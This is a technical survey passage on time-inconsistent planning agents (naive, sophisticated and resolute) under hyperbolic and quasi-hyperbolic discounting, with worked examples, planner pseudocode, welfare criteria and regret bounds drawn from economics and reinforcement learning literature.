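O'Donoghue and Rabin call naive agents "naifs" and sophisticated agents "sophisticates". They use "perception-perfect strategy" for a strategy that is best at every moment given the agent's current preferences and its beliefs, right or wrong, about its future behaviour. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) still uses the term in its econometric model, which assumes that the agent's strategy is a best response to using the same strategy in every later period.

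O'Donoghue and Rabin compare both types with "TCs", people with time-consistent preferences. A TC has no present bias, unlike a resolute agent, who keeps to the first self's plan even though that self is biased. One of their examples shows the difference. A person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in order, and the report brings the same later reward whenever the person writes it. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the first self values the films at 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5.

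A time-consistent agent writes the report on the first Saturday, when the cost is lowest. A resolute agent with β = 1/2 would write it on the second, because its self on the first Saturday prefers a discounted cost of 2.5 to an immediate cost of 3. The sophisticate also writes it on the second, because it knows that if it delayed again, it would not write the report until the fourth. The naif keeps expecting to write it the following week, so it delays until it has to miss the best film.

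Control theory studies similar problems, often in continuous time. Researchers there commonly call the resolute policy "precommitted" and the sophisticated one an "equilibrium" strategy. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), for instance, compares a "sophisticated (equilibrium)" agent with a naive one. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a naive shareholder who re-solves the whole problem at every moment and carries out only the current part of the solution. In continuous time this means changing course at every instant, which *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* calls practically impossible.

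### What each model claims about a real agent

In a resolute model, the first self can bind its successors. This may literally hold for a program. If a designer computes the first self's best policy once and the program follows it without replanning, no later self can change it. A program that replans at every step, with delays counted from the present, is naive unless its planner accounts for the later replanning.

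The claim is more controversial for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses it using the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still sail home, but whose preferences will change when he hears them. A naive Ulysses sails past unrestrained, expecting to continue home, but stays with the sirens. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts this and has his crew tie him to the mast. A Ulysses who was resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense would sail past unrestrained and continue home.

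Philosophers who defend resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen in 1990, usually have a different conflict in mind, in which an agent's attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count Ulysses among the cases where resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice. It also objects that choosing against one's own overall preferences seems to contradict what "preference" means, and this objection applies to Skalse and Abate's agent. If an agent cares about keeping its commitments, the value it assigns to outcomes should reflect that. In the gym example, we could subtract more than 1 from the reward for going home after buying a membership. The self at the gym would then prefer to exercise, and even the sophisticated agent would buy and exercise.

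If later choice points are not really free choices, as a defender of the resolute model may reply, then the problem has changed to one in which the agent makes a single decision at the start. The resolute model is therefore a good description of someone who has signed a binding contract, but applying it to someone who has only made a resolution needs further justification.

Modelling an agent as naive means assuming that it mispredicts its own behaviour and does not learn from the mistake. If the agent returned to the start of the gym example every month, it would buy a membership each time. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe similar behaviour in people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking but still predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

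A sophisticated agent is modelled as predicting its own behaviour correctly, but not as having more self-control. At the gym, it would go home just as the naive agent does. Unlike the naive agent, it can prepare for this if the environment allows it. Suppose the gym also sells, for an extra fee f, a contract that forces the agent to exercise. Buying the contract is worth 1 − f at the start, so the sophisticated agent buys it if f is below 1. The naive agent refuses to pay any fee because it expects to exercise anyway. The resolute agent also refuses, correctly expecting to exercise without the contract.

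For this reason, O'Donoghue and Rabin treat people's use of alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that restrict withdrawals) as evidence of sophistication. A refusal to commit is harder to interpret, because the person could be naive or could have no self-control problem.

Ordinary choices may not distinguish the models either. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins gives two agents with β = δ = 0.95 a choice between 100 dollars next week and 110 dollars in two weeks, and lets them reconsider next week. The naive agent first chooses the 110 but takes the 100 a week later, the same reversal as in the earlier dollar example. The sophisticated agent chooses the 100 from the beginning. Both end up with 100 dollars, and they differ only in what they said or believed beforehand.

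O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly sophisticated and partly naive, and they mention the intermediate case of a person who expects to be present-biased but underestimates how strongly. Skalse and Abate leave open which of their three models fits people best.

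## Planning with values indexed by delay

In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 to the self at the gym but 2 to the self one step earlier. A planner for a time-inconsistent agent therefore needs a value for each state at each delay from which some self may judge it, rather than a single V(s).

Evans and colleagues wrote such a planner for hyperbolic agents, with the aim of inferring people's preferences by running it in reverse. Let EU(s, d)[a] be the expected utility of taking action a in state s, as judged by the self d steps earlier. The planner computes it by the recursion

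EU(s, d)[a] = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d+1)[a′]],

where U(s, a) is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. In the Bellman equation, a factor γ multiplies everything after the next reward. Here nothing multiplies the second term, because each reward enters the sum with its full discount already applied. The delay rises by one at each step, so later rewards get smaller weights. Any other discount function can take the place of 1/(1 + kd).

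The agent follows a softmax rule, choosing action a at delay d with probability proportional to exp(αEU(s, d)[a]). When the agent really acts, d is 0. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent predicts it with delay d+1, as if its later self would still judge from the current self's position. The sophisticated agent predicts it with delay 0, the delay its later self will actually use.

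### Two functions that call each other

The recursion translates into two short functions. The first returns the agent's choice probabilities, and the second returns the value of an action.

```
choose(s, d):
    for each action a available in s:
        weight[a] = exp(alpha * value(s, a, d))
    return probabilities proportional to weight

value(s, a, d):
    total = U(s, a) / (1 + k*d)
    if the episode ends after a:
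        return total
    for each next state s2, with probability p:
        for each action a2, with probability q
                under choose(s2, PREDICTED):      # <- the only difference
            total = total + p * q * value(s2, a2, d+1)
    return total
```

PREDICTED is d+1 for the naive agent and 0 for the sophisticated agent. To act in state s, both call choose(s, 0).

In the gym example with k = 1 and α large enough to make mistakes negligible, the value of buying a membership is the reward of −1 plus the value of what the agent is predicted to do at the gym. The naive agent predicts this by calling choose(gym, 1), which compares 2 for exercising with 0 for going home and returns "exercise", so buying is worth −1 + 2 = 1. The sophisticated agent calls choose(gym, 0), which compares −1 with 0 and returns "go home". Buying is worth −1 + 0 = −1, so the agent does not buy.

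The sophisticated agent predicts a future action using delay 0 but values the same action using delay d+1. Setting both delays to 0 would produce an agent that does not discount, because every reward would enter the sum with a weight of 1.

Evans and colleagues model only these two agents, but the same functions can also produce the resolute agent. It predicts its later choices with delay d+1, as the naive agent does. When it acts at step t, however, it calls choose(s, t), so it still evaluates outcomes from its first self's point of view.

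| Agent | Delay when predicting a later choice | Delay when acting at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | d+1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | d+1 | t |

The original program is in WebPPL, a language for writing probabilistic models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016) expanded it into an interactive online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, and the *webppl-agents* library provides ready-made agents and environments. WebPPL no longer has active maintainers, so the book's website runs its examples on a 2019 build. The volunteer project StampyAI also distributes the chapters in a dataset of writing on AI alignment.

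Evans and colleagues model an agent that does not know which state it is in by replacing the state with a probability distribution over states. The agent updates this distribution after each observation, including the observations it imagines while planning. The predicted delay is still d+1 or 0, so an agent can have false beliefs about the world, its own later choices, or both.

### The number of values to store

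As written, the two functions repeat a lot of work. The online book illustrates this with an agent on a line of integers that can move left, move right or stay. The number of action sequences triples with each step, reaching 2,187 after seven. But many sequences lead to the same place. Three two-step sequences return to the starting point, for example, and the program plans from there separately each time. Only 49 combinations of position and time are possible at the seven moments of choice, so memoisation, which stores each result the first time the program computes it, avoids most of the work.

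For a time-inconsistent agent, the stored results need a delay as well as a state. Suppose there are N locations and T steps, and the state includes the time. A standard planner stores results for at most NT states. The naive agent needs no more than that to choose its first action, because a state t steps ahead only ever appears with delay t. The sophisticated agent also needs to know what the self at each step will do, and that self judges from delay 0. A state t steps ahead therefore appears with every delay from 0 to t, which makes at most

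N(1 + 2 + ... + T) = NT(T + 1)/2

state-delay pairs. With 20 locations and 11 steps, these limits are 220 and 1,320.

The comparison changes over a whole episode. The sophisticated agent's first calculation covers everything it will do later, but the naive agent has to plan again after each step with the delay reset to 0, though only from the states it reaches. If it had to plan from every state at every step, it would need the same 1,320 pairs.

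Some discount functions allow the program to stop early. The book describes a "reward-myopic" agent that plans as if time would run out after a fixed number of steps, which amounts to constant-horizon discounting. Its program can return zero once the delay reaches that limit. Hyperbolic weights never reach zero, so cutting them off introduces some error.

The book also uses the delay to limit learning instead of reward. Its "update-myopic" agent plans as if it will stop learning from observations after a few steps, although it will go on learning. The book compares this with the naive agent's mistake and finds a similar one in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. While learning, a Q-learning program usually takes some random actions to explore, but it estimates values as if it will always take the best action. The related algorithm SARSA includes the random actions in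 its estimates.

### Why imagined choices are too noisy

Softmax choice gives the naive agent a second false belief, which has nothing to do with changing preferences. The rule depends on the absolute difference between two values, and discounting shrinks that difference. Suppose the agent will at some point choose between an immediate reward of 1 and an immediate reward of 0. No self would ever prefer the 0. With α = 2 and k = 1, the agent will take the 1 with probability 0.88 when the time comes. The naive agent predicts something else:

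| Delay of the imagined choice | Difference in value | Predicted probability of taking the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Nine steps before the choice, the naive agent expects to choose almost at random. It therefore values the choice less than a guaranteed reward of 0.7 received at the same time, although the choice would bring it 0.88 on average. A naive agent that maximises exactly never gives up reward to restrict its later options, but this agent might, because it underestimates how well it will choose.

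An exponential agent programmed in this way has the same fault. With γ = 0.9 and α = 2, it predicts from ten steps away that it will take the reward of 1 with probability 0.67. Skalse and Abate's result that naive and sophisticated agents coincide under exponential discounting therefore does not hold for softmax agents. The effect would change the actual behaviour of a resolute agent. Its delay grows with every step, so its actions would become more random as the episode went on.

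The sophisticated agent avoids the problem because it predicts each choice using the delay that will apply when it makes that choice. For the naive agent, a simple fix is to multiply the values by 1 + kd before applying the softmax rule. This keeps the values in the same order, and in the example the predicted probability becomes 0.88 at every delay. The problem also disappears as α grows. Many of the book's examples set α to 1,000, which makes the problem negligible unless two options have nearly equal values.

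### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two agents with a gridworld, a map of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. Someone leaves work and chooses where to eat from a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives an immediate reward on arrival, for the taste of the food, and a delayed reward one step later, for how the person feels afterwards.

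In the online book's version of the map, the southern donut shop is four moves from the start and the northern one is five. The cafe is seven moves away by the direct route, which passes next to the northern donut shop. A detour to the east avoids the shop but takes nine moves. The agent cannot turn back.

The book leaves it to the reader to find rewards that explain both agents' paths. One solution has k = 1, donuts worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, the cafe worth −10 on arrival and 20 a step later, and noodles worth nothing. If we ignore the small cost of walking, a donut shop n moves away has the value 10/(n+1) − 10/(n+2), and the cafe has the value −10/(n+1) + 20/(n+2). Along the direct route, these come to:

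| Position | Moves to northern donut shop | Value | Moves to cafe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0.24 | 7 | 0.97 |
| Turn-off for the detour | 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.19 |
| One square before the shop | 2 | 0.83 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Beside the shop | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.50 |

Alice, the naive agent, sets off for the cafe by the direct route. At the start, her program predicts her choice beside the shop by calling `choose` with a delay of 4. This gives values of 0.24 for the donuts and 0.97 for the cafe, so the program predicts that she will walk on. One square before the shop, she still prefers the cafe. At the next square, she prefers the donuts and goes in. She eats donuts five moves from her starting point, although an identical shop was only four moves away.

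Beth, the sophisticated agent, has the same rewards and discounting. Her program calls `choose` with a delay of 0 for the square beside the shop, compares 1.67 with 1.50 and predicts she would go in. The direct route would therefore take her to the donuts in five moves, which is worth 0.24. The southern donut shop is worth 0.33 and the detour to the cafe 0.82, so she takes the detour.

If the detour were closed, Beth would go to the southern donut shop because she would not expect to get past the northern one. If the cafe's delayed reward were 21 instead of 20, the cafe would be worth 1.70 from beside the northern shop, and Alice would walk past the shop. Beth would predict that she would do the same, so she would take the direct route too.

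Without softmax noise, a time-consistent agent with these options would follow neither path. It would go to the nearer shop if it wanted donuts and take the shorter route if it wanted the cafe.

### A task with a deadline

The agents can also differ when there is no temptation to avoid. In the book's procrastination problem, an agent has to do an unpleasant task before a deadline. Each day it can work or wait. Working brings an immediate penalty and a reward one day later, and the reward shrinks slightly with each day of waiting. An agent that does not discount works on the first day if the task is worth doing. According to the book, the naive hyperbolic agent puts the work off until the last possible day, even if that is a month away.

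In an example with k = 2, working has a cost of 1 and brings a reward of 4 that falls by 0.1 for each day of waiting. The agent has ten days and must work by day 9 to receive the reward on day 10. On day 1, working immediately is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working on day 2 is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. The naive agent therefore waits, expecting to work the next day. It makes the same choice each day until day 9, when waiting would forfeit the reward. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, so the agent works.

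The sophisticated agent's plan comes from working backwards from day 9.

| Day | Value of working now | If it waits, it will work on | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 | never | 0 | work |
| 8 | 0.10 | day 9 | 0.31 | wait |
| 7 | 0.13 | day 9 | 0.26 | wait |
| 6 | 0.17 | day 9 | 0.21 | wait |
| 5 | 0.20 | day 9 | 0.18 | work |
| 4 | 0.23 | day 5 | 0.39 | wait |
| 3 | 0.27 | day 5 | 0.31 | wait |
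| 2 | 0.30 | day 5 | 0.26 | work |
| 1 | 0.33 | day 2 | 0.45 | wait |

The agent works on day 2. It would still rather work on day 3, but it knows that on day 3 it would wait until day 5, and it prefers working immediately to a three-day delay. The agent never faces the choices shown for days 3 to 9, but the program needs them to compute the choice on day 2.

### Two value functions for quasi-hyperbolic agents

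Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, one value function that discounts by δ alone can replace the values at every delay except 0. The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², …, so from delay 1 onward each weight is δ times the one before. The values at delays 1 and 10, for example, therefore differ only by a constant factor and give the same ranking of a state's possible futures.

For the naive agent, this function is the ordinary optimal value function V*, which satisfies the Bellman equation with γ = δ. In each state, the agent chooses the action that maximises

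E[r + βδV*(s′)].

Economists usually describe this agent as believing that its later selves will have β = 1. This is the same mistake as in the hyperbolic case, because the current self also discounts by δ alone when it compares two later steps.

The sophisticated agent has to use the value of what it will really do. Its policy π chooses, in each state, the action that maximises

E[r + βδVπ(s′)],

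where Vπ is the value of following π with δ alone:

Vπ(s) = E[r + δVπ(s′)].

The second equation uses the action that π selects. The factor β influences this choice but does not appear in the equation.

In the gym example with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14 when discounted only by δ, so V*(gym) = 14. The naive agent therefore values buying a membership at −1 + 14/2 = 6. Once at the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and goes home. The sophisticated agent predicts that it will go home, so Vπ(gym) = 0 and it values buying a membership at −1.

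Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, sets up saving decisions in the same way, with a "current-value function" for the self who is choosing and a "continuation-value function" for what follows. The procedure starts from any guess at the continuation values, finds the action that maximises the current value in each state, and then uses those actions to calculate new continuation values with δ alone. If there is a fixed last step, we can do this once for each step, working backwards. Otherwise, we have to repeat it, and the values may not converge.

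Ordinary value iteration stores the value that the agent maximises, but a program planning for a quasi-hyperbolic agent must store a different value. If it stored the maximised value, it would apply β again at every step, so a reward three steps away would get the weight β³δ³ instead of βδ³. The program would then be modelling an exponential agent with γ = βδ, whose plans are consistent over time.

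Laibson's savings example gives an idea of the size of this error. For a person with logarithmic utility, β = 2/3 and δ = 0.99 per year, the mistaken program uses γ = 0.66 and would keep consumption constant only at an interest rate of about 52%. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would require 1%, and Laibson's answer for the sophisticated agent is about 1.5%. The sophisticated agent's rate is low because the next self will spend only about 1.5% of any extra savings and pass on the rest. Most of what today's self saves therefore pays for consumption further in the future, and today's self is patient about trade-offs between later years.

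The naive agent is the easiest to add to existing software because a standard planner already computes V*. *Impatient Robinson* is a tutorial for respy, a package that solves economic models of repeated choice. It makes a standard agent naive by adding one parameter, β = 0.4, to a model with δ = 0.95. Robinson chooses between fishing, which makes him a better fisherman later, and lying in a hammock, which he enjoys now. A sophisticated Robinson would need a different solver, because β would then affect the continuation values as well as the final choice.

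Setting δ = 1 makes many such problems solvable by hand. Earlier work used this setting to derive formulas for an agent's behaviour in tasks that require gradual progress. *Delta Matters*, by Akagi and Kurashima, relaxes this restriction.

### Partial naivety

People may know that they are present-biased without knowing how strongly. Laibson cites evidence that people often overestimate how much they will exercise or work, as a naive agent would. He also notes that they seldom buy commitment for its own sake, and offers three explanations: this partial naivety, the cost of commitment, and the value of flexibility when circumstances may change.

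O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled this intermediate case in 2001 by giving the agent a predicted present bias β̂, which lies between β and 1. The calculation has two stages. First, we find the policy π̂ of a sophisticated agent whose present bias really is β̂, and its value V̂ by δ alone. The partially naive agent expects its later selves to follow π̂, so in each state it chooses the action that maximises

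E[r + βδV̂(s′)].

The agent is sophisticated if β̂ = β and naive if β̂ = 1. In the naive case, the policy π̂ is optimal under discounting by δ alone, and V̂ equals V*.

The effect of slight naivety depends on the problem. In one of Laibson's models, a person must do a task whose cost varies randomly from day to day, and each day of delay brings a further loss. Suppose the cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the daily loss is 1/2, β = 2/3 and δ = 1. A person with no present bias would do the task on the first day whatever its cost, because that cost is at most 1, while waiting brings a loss of 1/2 plus an average task cost of 1/2 the next day. A present-biased person does the task only if today's cost is below some threshold.

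| Predicted bias β̂ | Does the task if the cost is below | Chance of delay each day |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (sophisticated) | 0.707 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.680 | 32% |
| 1 (naive) | 0.667 | 33% |

The naive person waits more often because they expect to do the task tomorrow without fail, which makes waiting look better than it is. But the difference is small, and behaviour changes smoothly with β̂.

Another of Laibson's examples has no randomness. A project costs (3/2)^t if the agent does it in period t, and it must be finished by a deadline T. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the agent always prefers doing the project next period to doing it now, because the discounted cost is 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4 of the present cost. It prefers doing the project now to waiting two periods, because the discounted cost would then be 1/2 × 9/4 = 9/8 of the present cost. The naive agent always expects to do the project in the next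 period, so it waits until the deadline. The sophisticated agent would do the project at the deadline or any even number of periods before it. If T = 10 and the agent starts in period 1, the sophisticated agent does the project in period 2 at a cost of 2.25, while the naive agent does it in period 10 at a cost of 57.7.

Laibson remarks that partially naive agents can make the naive agent's mistake here. Whether they do depends on β̂. If β̂ is above 2/3, the agent predicts that its next self will not want to wait, because β̂ × 3/2 is greater than 1. It therefore expects the project to get done in the next period and postpones it every time, as the fully naive agent does. If β̂ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the agent makes the same predictions as the sophisticated agent and behaves the same way. An agent whose true present bias is 0.5 loses nothing by believing it is 0.65, but incurs a cost more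 than 25 times as large if it believes it is 0.68.

Hyperbolic agents have no equally simple scale from sophisticated to naive. Lowering a sophisticated agent's estimate of its own k does not make it naive. With a predicted k of 0, it would expect its later selves not to discount at all, whereas a naive agent expects them to discount as its current self does, with delays measured from the current self's point in time.

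## What a naive agent loses, and by whose standard

An agent that discounts exponentially ranks its policies the same way at every time step. A time-inconsistent agent's selves at different times can rank policies differently, so we have to choose which self's ranking to use before we can measure how much the agent loses by replanning. Researchers use several standards, which can lead to different assessments of the same behaviour.

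### One delay, several verdicts

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the four Saturdays, writing a report means missing that day's film. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the sophisticated agent writes it on the second Saturday and the naive agent on the fourth. The table shows each self's loss for each writing date, assuming that a self ignores films it has already missed.

| Report written on | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 | Undiscounted |
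|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Saturday | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2nd Saturday | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3rd Saturday | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4th Saturday | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 13 |

Lattimore and Hutter use first-self regret, the value an agent loses as measured by the first self's weights. The second Saturday is best by those weights, and the sophisticated agent chooses it, so it has no regret, while the naive agent has a regret of 4. *Here, there and everywhere* applies the same standard to a control problem in which the agent's target moves with its current state. The naive strategy exerts more control early on than the sophisticated one, and its expected cost, judged from time 0, is higher at every positive penalty. The gap widens as the penalty grows.

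This standard lets the preferences of one self override those of the others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) objects that preferences change, and that the present generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' wishes. The starting point is also arbitrary. On the Friday before the first Saturday, the person would have counted every film at half its worth and would have wanted to write the report on the first Saturday.

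The long-run criterion, which economists take from O'Donoghue and Rabin, drops β and discounts by δ alone. It gives the same ranking as that Friday self. Here δ = 1, so the criterion adds up the costs. The first Saturday is best, and relative to it the sophisticated agent loses 2 and the naive agent loses 10. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) separates the decision rule that a person follows from the criterion by which we judge the result, and notes that a criterion may treat the moments when short-run utility prevails as mistakes. Whether β is a mistake or a real preference is then a question about values, which a good fit to behaviour cannot answer. Hyperbolic agents are harder to judge this way because their weights contain no δ that we could keep after removing the bias.

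Computer experiments often score agents by undiscounted or average reward. Average reward suits tasks that repeat, but over an endless run a single gain or loss averages out to zero. Both measures can also make it hard to separate the effects of consistency and patience. *Decoupling Time and Risk* reports that an agent that keeps the first self's hyperbolic weights performs better on Atari video games than an earlier agent with a stationary policy. But keeping those weights also makes an agent more patient during the game, so we cannot credit the whole improvement to consistency.

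The most cautious standard is the Pareto criterion, under which one plan is better than another only if some self prefers it and no self prefers the other. By this standard, the naive agent's fourth Saturday is worse than the first or the second, because it leaves all four selves worse off. But the criterion does not rank the first and second Saturdays, because self 1 prefers the second and self 2 prefers the first. It does not even rank the third above the fourth, because self 3 prefers the fourth.

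Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, criticise the Pareto criterion for these gaps. They propose setting each self's worst available outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then adding up the selves' scores. The totals for the four Saturdays are 3.88, 3.23, 2.01 and 0.19, which rank them in the same order as the long-run criterion.

Peitler and Schlag also object that long-run utility violates the Pareto principle. That depends on which selves count. In the earlier exercise example, with a cost of 8 now, a benefit of 10 later and β = 0.7, the self who has to choose prefers a nap, while the long-run criterion favours exercise by 2. If nobody else counts, the criterion overrides a unanimous preference. If the later self who enjoys the benefit counts too, there is no unanimity to override. More generally, suppose δ = 1, every step has a self, and each self ignores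 the past. The undiscounted total then equals

V₁ + (1 − β)V₂ + (1 − β)²V₃ + ...,

where Vₖ is self k's value for the plan. All the coefficients are positive, so a plan that every self prefers must also have the higher total.

### A reward postponed for ever

In Lattimore and Hutter's most extreme example, the naive agent does badly by all these standards except average reward. The environment is the stopping problem described earlier, where the one-off reward is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent uses constant-horizon discounting with H = 2, so it ignores everything after the next step.

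At the first step, the naive agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the second step, a reward of 3/4 has come within its horizon, so it waits again. It does the same at every later step and never collects anything. An agent that had the same weights but predicted its own delays would stop within two steps.

An exponential agent also waits for a while, but it stops at the step it planned from the start. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 raises the reward by a factor of 1 + 1/(t(t + 2)), which approaches 1, while discounting always multiplies it by γ. The agent therefore stops at the first step where (t + 1)² is at least 1/(1 − γ). Even with γ = 0.999, this is only step 31, where the reward is 31/32.

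The naive agent's first self expected 2/3 and got nothing, so its regret is 2/3. Later selves lose even more, measured by their own weights. Stopping at any step would benefit at least one self and harm none, so waiting for ever is also worse by the Pareto criterion. But the average reward per step is zero for every policy, including the best ones, because the reward comes only once.

Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of horizon. But Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs seldom seem seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits.

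### Why nearly consistent weights do little harm

The two-step agent's selves disagree strongly because each gives full weight to a step that the previous self ignored. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small disagreements can cause only small regret if every reward lies between 0 and 1.

The case of two selves shows why. Let x be the rewards from step 2 onward under self 1's plan, and let y be the rewards from step 2 onward when self 2 replans. Self 2 values y at least as highly as x, so self 1's loss, the sum of d₁(t)(xₜ − yₜ), is at most the sum of (d₁(t) − d₂(t))(xₜ − yₜ). Since xₜ and yₜ differ by at most 1, the loss is at most the sum of |d₁(t) − d₂(t)|.

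This last sum is the distance D(1, 2) between the two selves' weights. In general, D(j, k) adds up the differences between the weights of selves j and k over all the steps that both still have ahead of them. With more selves, the bound becomes

first-self regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + ... + D(T − 1, T),

where T is the first step from which the first self's best plan has an expected value of at most ε left. The agent can lose a little each time it replans, so the distances between neighbouring selves add up.

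Before applying the bound, we should put the columns of weights on a common scale. Otherwise, the weights of two exponential selves that both start from 1 look far apart, even though the selves agree about everything. Rescaling a self's weights doesn't change its choices, so we can scale each later column to match self 1's as closely as possible.

Suppose a program discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 but looks only m steps ahead. After rescaling, neighbouring selves disagree about only one distant step, and the bound on the agent's loss is less than 20 × 0.9^m. For m = 50 this is about 0.1, while the most the first self could get is almost 10. For m = 2 the bound exceeds the value of the best possible plan, so it guarantees nothing. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that, in practice, rounding errors and distant cut-offs do not seriously disturb a consistent agent.

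The same calculation works for quasi-hyperbolic agents, whose selves disagree only about the weight of the present. As the horizon grows, the bound approaches (1 − β)δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, the first self's regret is at most 1.9 out of a possible 18.1 for β = 0.9, and at most 5.7 out of a possible 14.3 for β = 0.7.

The bound is also nearly tight. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent whose selves give no weight to the current reward and a small weight δ to every later reward before some step T. At any step, the agent can start collecting a steady reward of nearly 1 per step, and waiting one more step makes that reward very slightly larger. Each self ignores the current reward, so it sees no loss from waiting, and the agent waits until almost no time is left. The first self loses about δ for every step of waiting, which is about as much as the bound allows.

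The first self can therefore lose a lot even when the distance between neighbouring selves is small. If δ = 0.01 and about a hundred steps matter, each pair of neighbours disagrees by only 0.01, but the first self loses almost everything it could have had.

### The AIXIjs experiment

In 2017, Lamont and colleagues looked for such losses by adding general discount functions to AIXIjs, a browser-based platform for demonstrating reinforcement learning agents. Their agent could take 4 points immediately or work six steps for 1,000. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earned 792 points, and always working for the large one earned 33,000.

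The hyperbolic agent was run with eleven values of κ from 1.0 to 3.0. At κ = 1.8, its plan at every step was 0111111000, where 0 means taking the small reward and 1 means working. The plan was always to take 4 points now and start work at the next step, so the agent never started. The plan ends in zeros because the program looked only ten steps ahead, which left no time to earn a second large reward.

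Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one that the previous step's plan had predicted. They counted 200 such actions at κ = 1.8 and none at the other values. They ignored older plans because the far end of a plan was unreliable so close to the search limit. The count can therefore miss an agent that revises its plans gradually. If the agent changes the action it planned for two steps ahead and then follows the revised plan, the count stays at zero, although the agent has abandoned its original plan.

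The procrastination at κ = 1.8 does not follow from the paper's printed formula. If the agent starts work immediately, the 1,000 points arrive after five steps and are worth 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100. If it takes the small reward first, they are worth 1000/(1 + 1.8 × 6) = 84.7. Waiting loses about 15 discounted points and gains 4, so an exact planner would start work at once.

The reported effect of κ is also the opposite of what would be expected. A higher κ means steeper discounting, which should favour the small reward, but the agent took the small reward at every κ up to 1.8 and pursued the large one above that. An exact planner using the printed formula would pursue the large reward at all eleven values of κ.

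Random sampling in the planner is an unlikely explanation, because the program produced the same plan at every step. The exponential agents in the same experiment at least shifted in the right direction as γ rose, taking the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and the large one from 0.6. The fault may therefore be in how the program computed or used the hyperbolic weights.

A hyperbolic agent can still procrastinate forever in this environment, but only if κ is about 8 or more. At κ = 10, starting now is worth 19.6 and waiting one step is worth 4 + 16.4 = 20.4. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never starts. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration of the idea, and its numbers should not be used as evidence about hyperbolic discounting.

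### Procrastination as a path through a graph

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, determined how bad naive planning can get across a large class of tasks, which a single environment cannot show. They represented each task as a graph in which an agent has to get from a start node to a goal. The nodes are stages of progress, the edges are actions with costs, and no route returns to an earlier node.

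The agent is naive and quasi-hyperbolic with δ = 1. At each node, it looks for the path to the goal that minimises

cost of the next edge + β × (cost of all later edges).

A naive agent follows the first edge of its chosen path, then chooses again from the new node. In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, β = 1/2 and two of the three paths begin with the same edge to node c.

| Path | Edge costs | True cost | Seen from the start | Seen from c |
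|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a and b | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| Through c and d | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Through c and e | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets off for c, intending to continue through d. At c it takes the low-cost edge to e instead, and so follows the most expensive of the three paths. The first self's regret is only 1, because it saw the planned path as costing 16 and the path taken as costing 17. Kleinberg and Oren judge the agent by true costs, which is the long-run criterion with δ = 1. Their cost ratio is the agent's true cost divided by that of the cheapest path, here 26/20 = 1.3.

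The cost ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose the nodes form a line, numbered 0 to n. Moving to the next node is free, and from node j the agent can go directly to the goal at a cost of μ^j, where μ is greater than 1 but less than 1/β. At node j, finishing from the next node appears to cost βμ^(j+1), which is less than μ^j because βμ is below 1. The agent therefore moves on every time until it reaches the last node, where it finishes at a cost of μⁿ instead of the 1 it would have cost at the start. With β = 1/2 and μ = 1.5, the cost is about 58 after ten delays and about 3,300 after twenty. Laibson's project with a deadline has the same structure.

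This result is consistent with the continuity bound, which limits the regret in absolute terms when no reward or cost exceeds 1. If we scale the costs so that the final one is 1, the best path's cost is close to 0. The regret is then less than 1, but the ratio is still very large.

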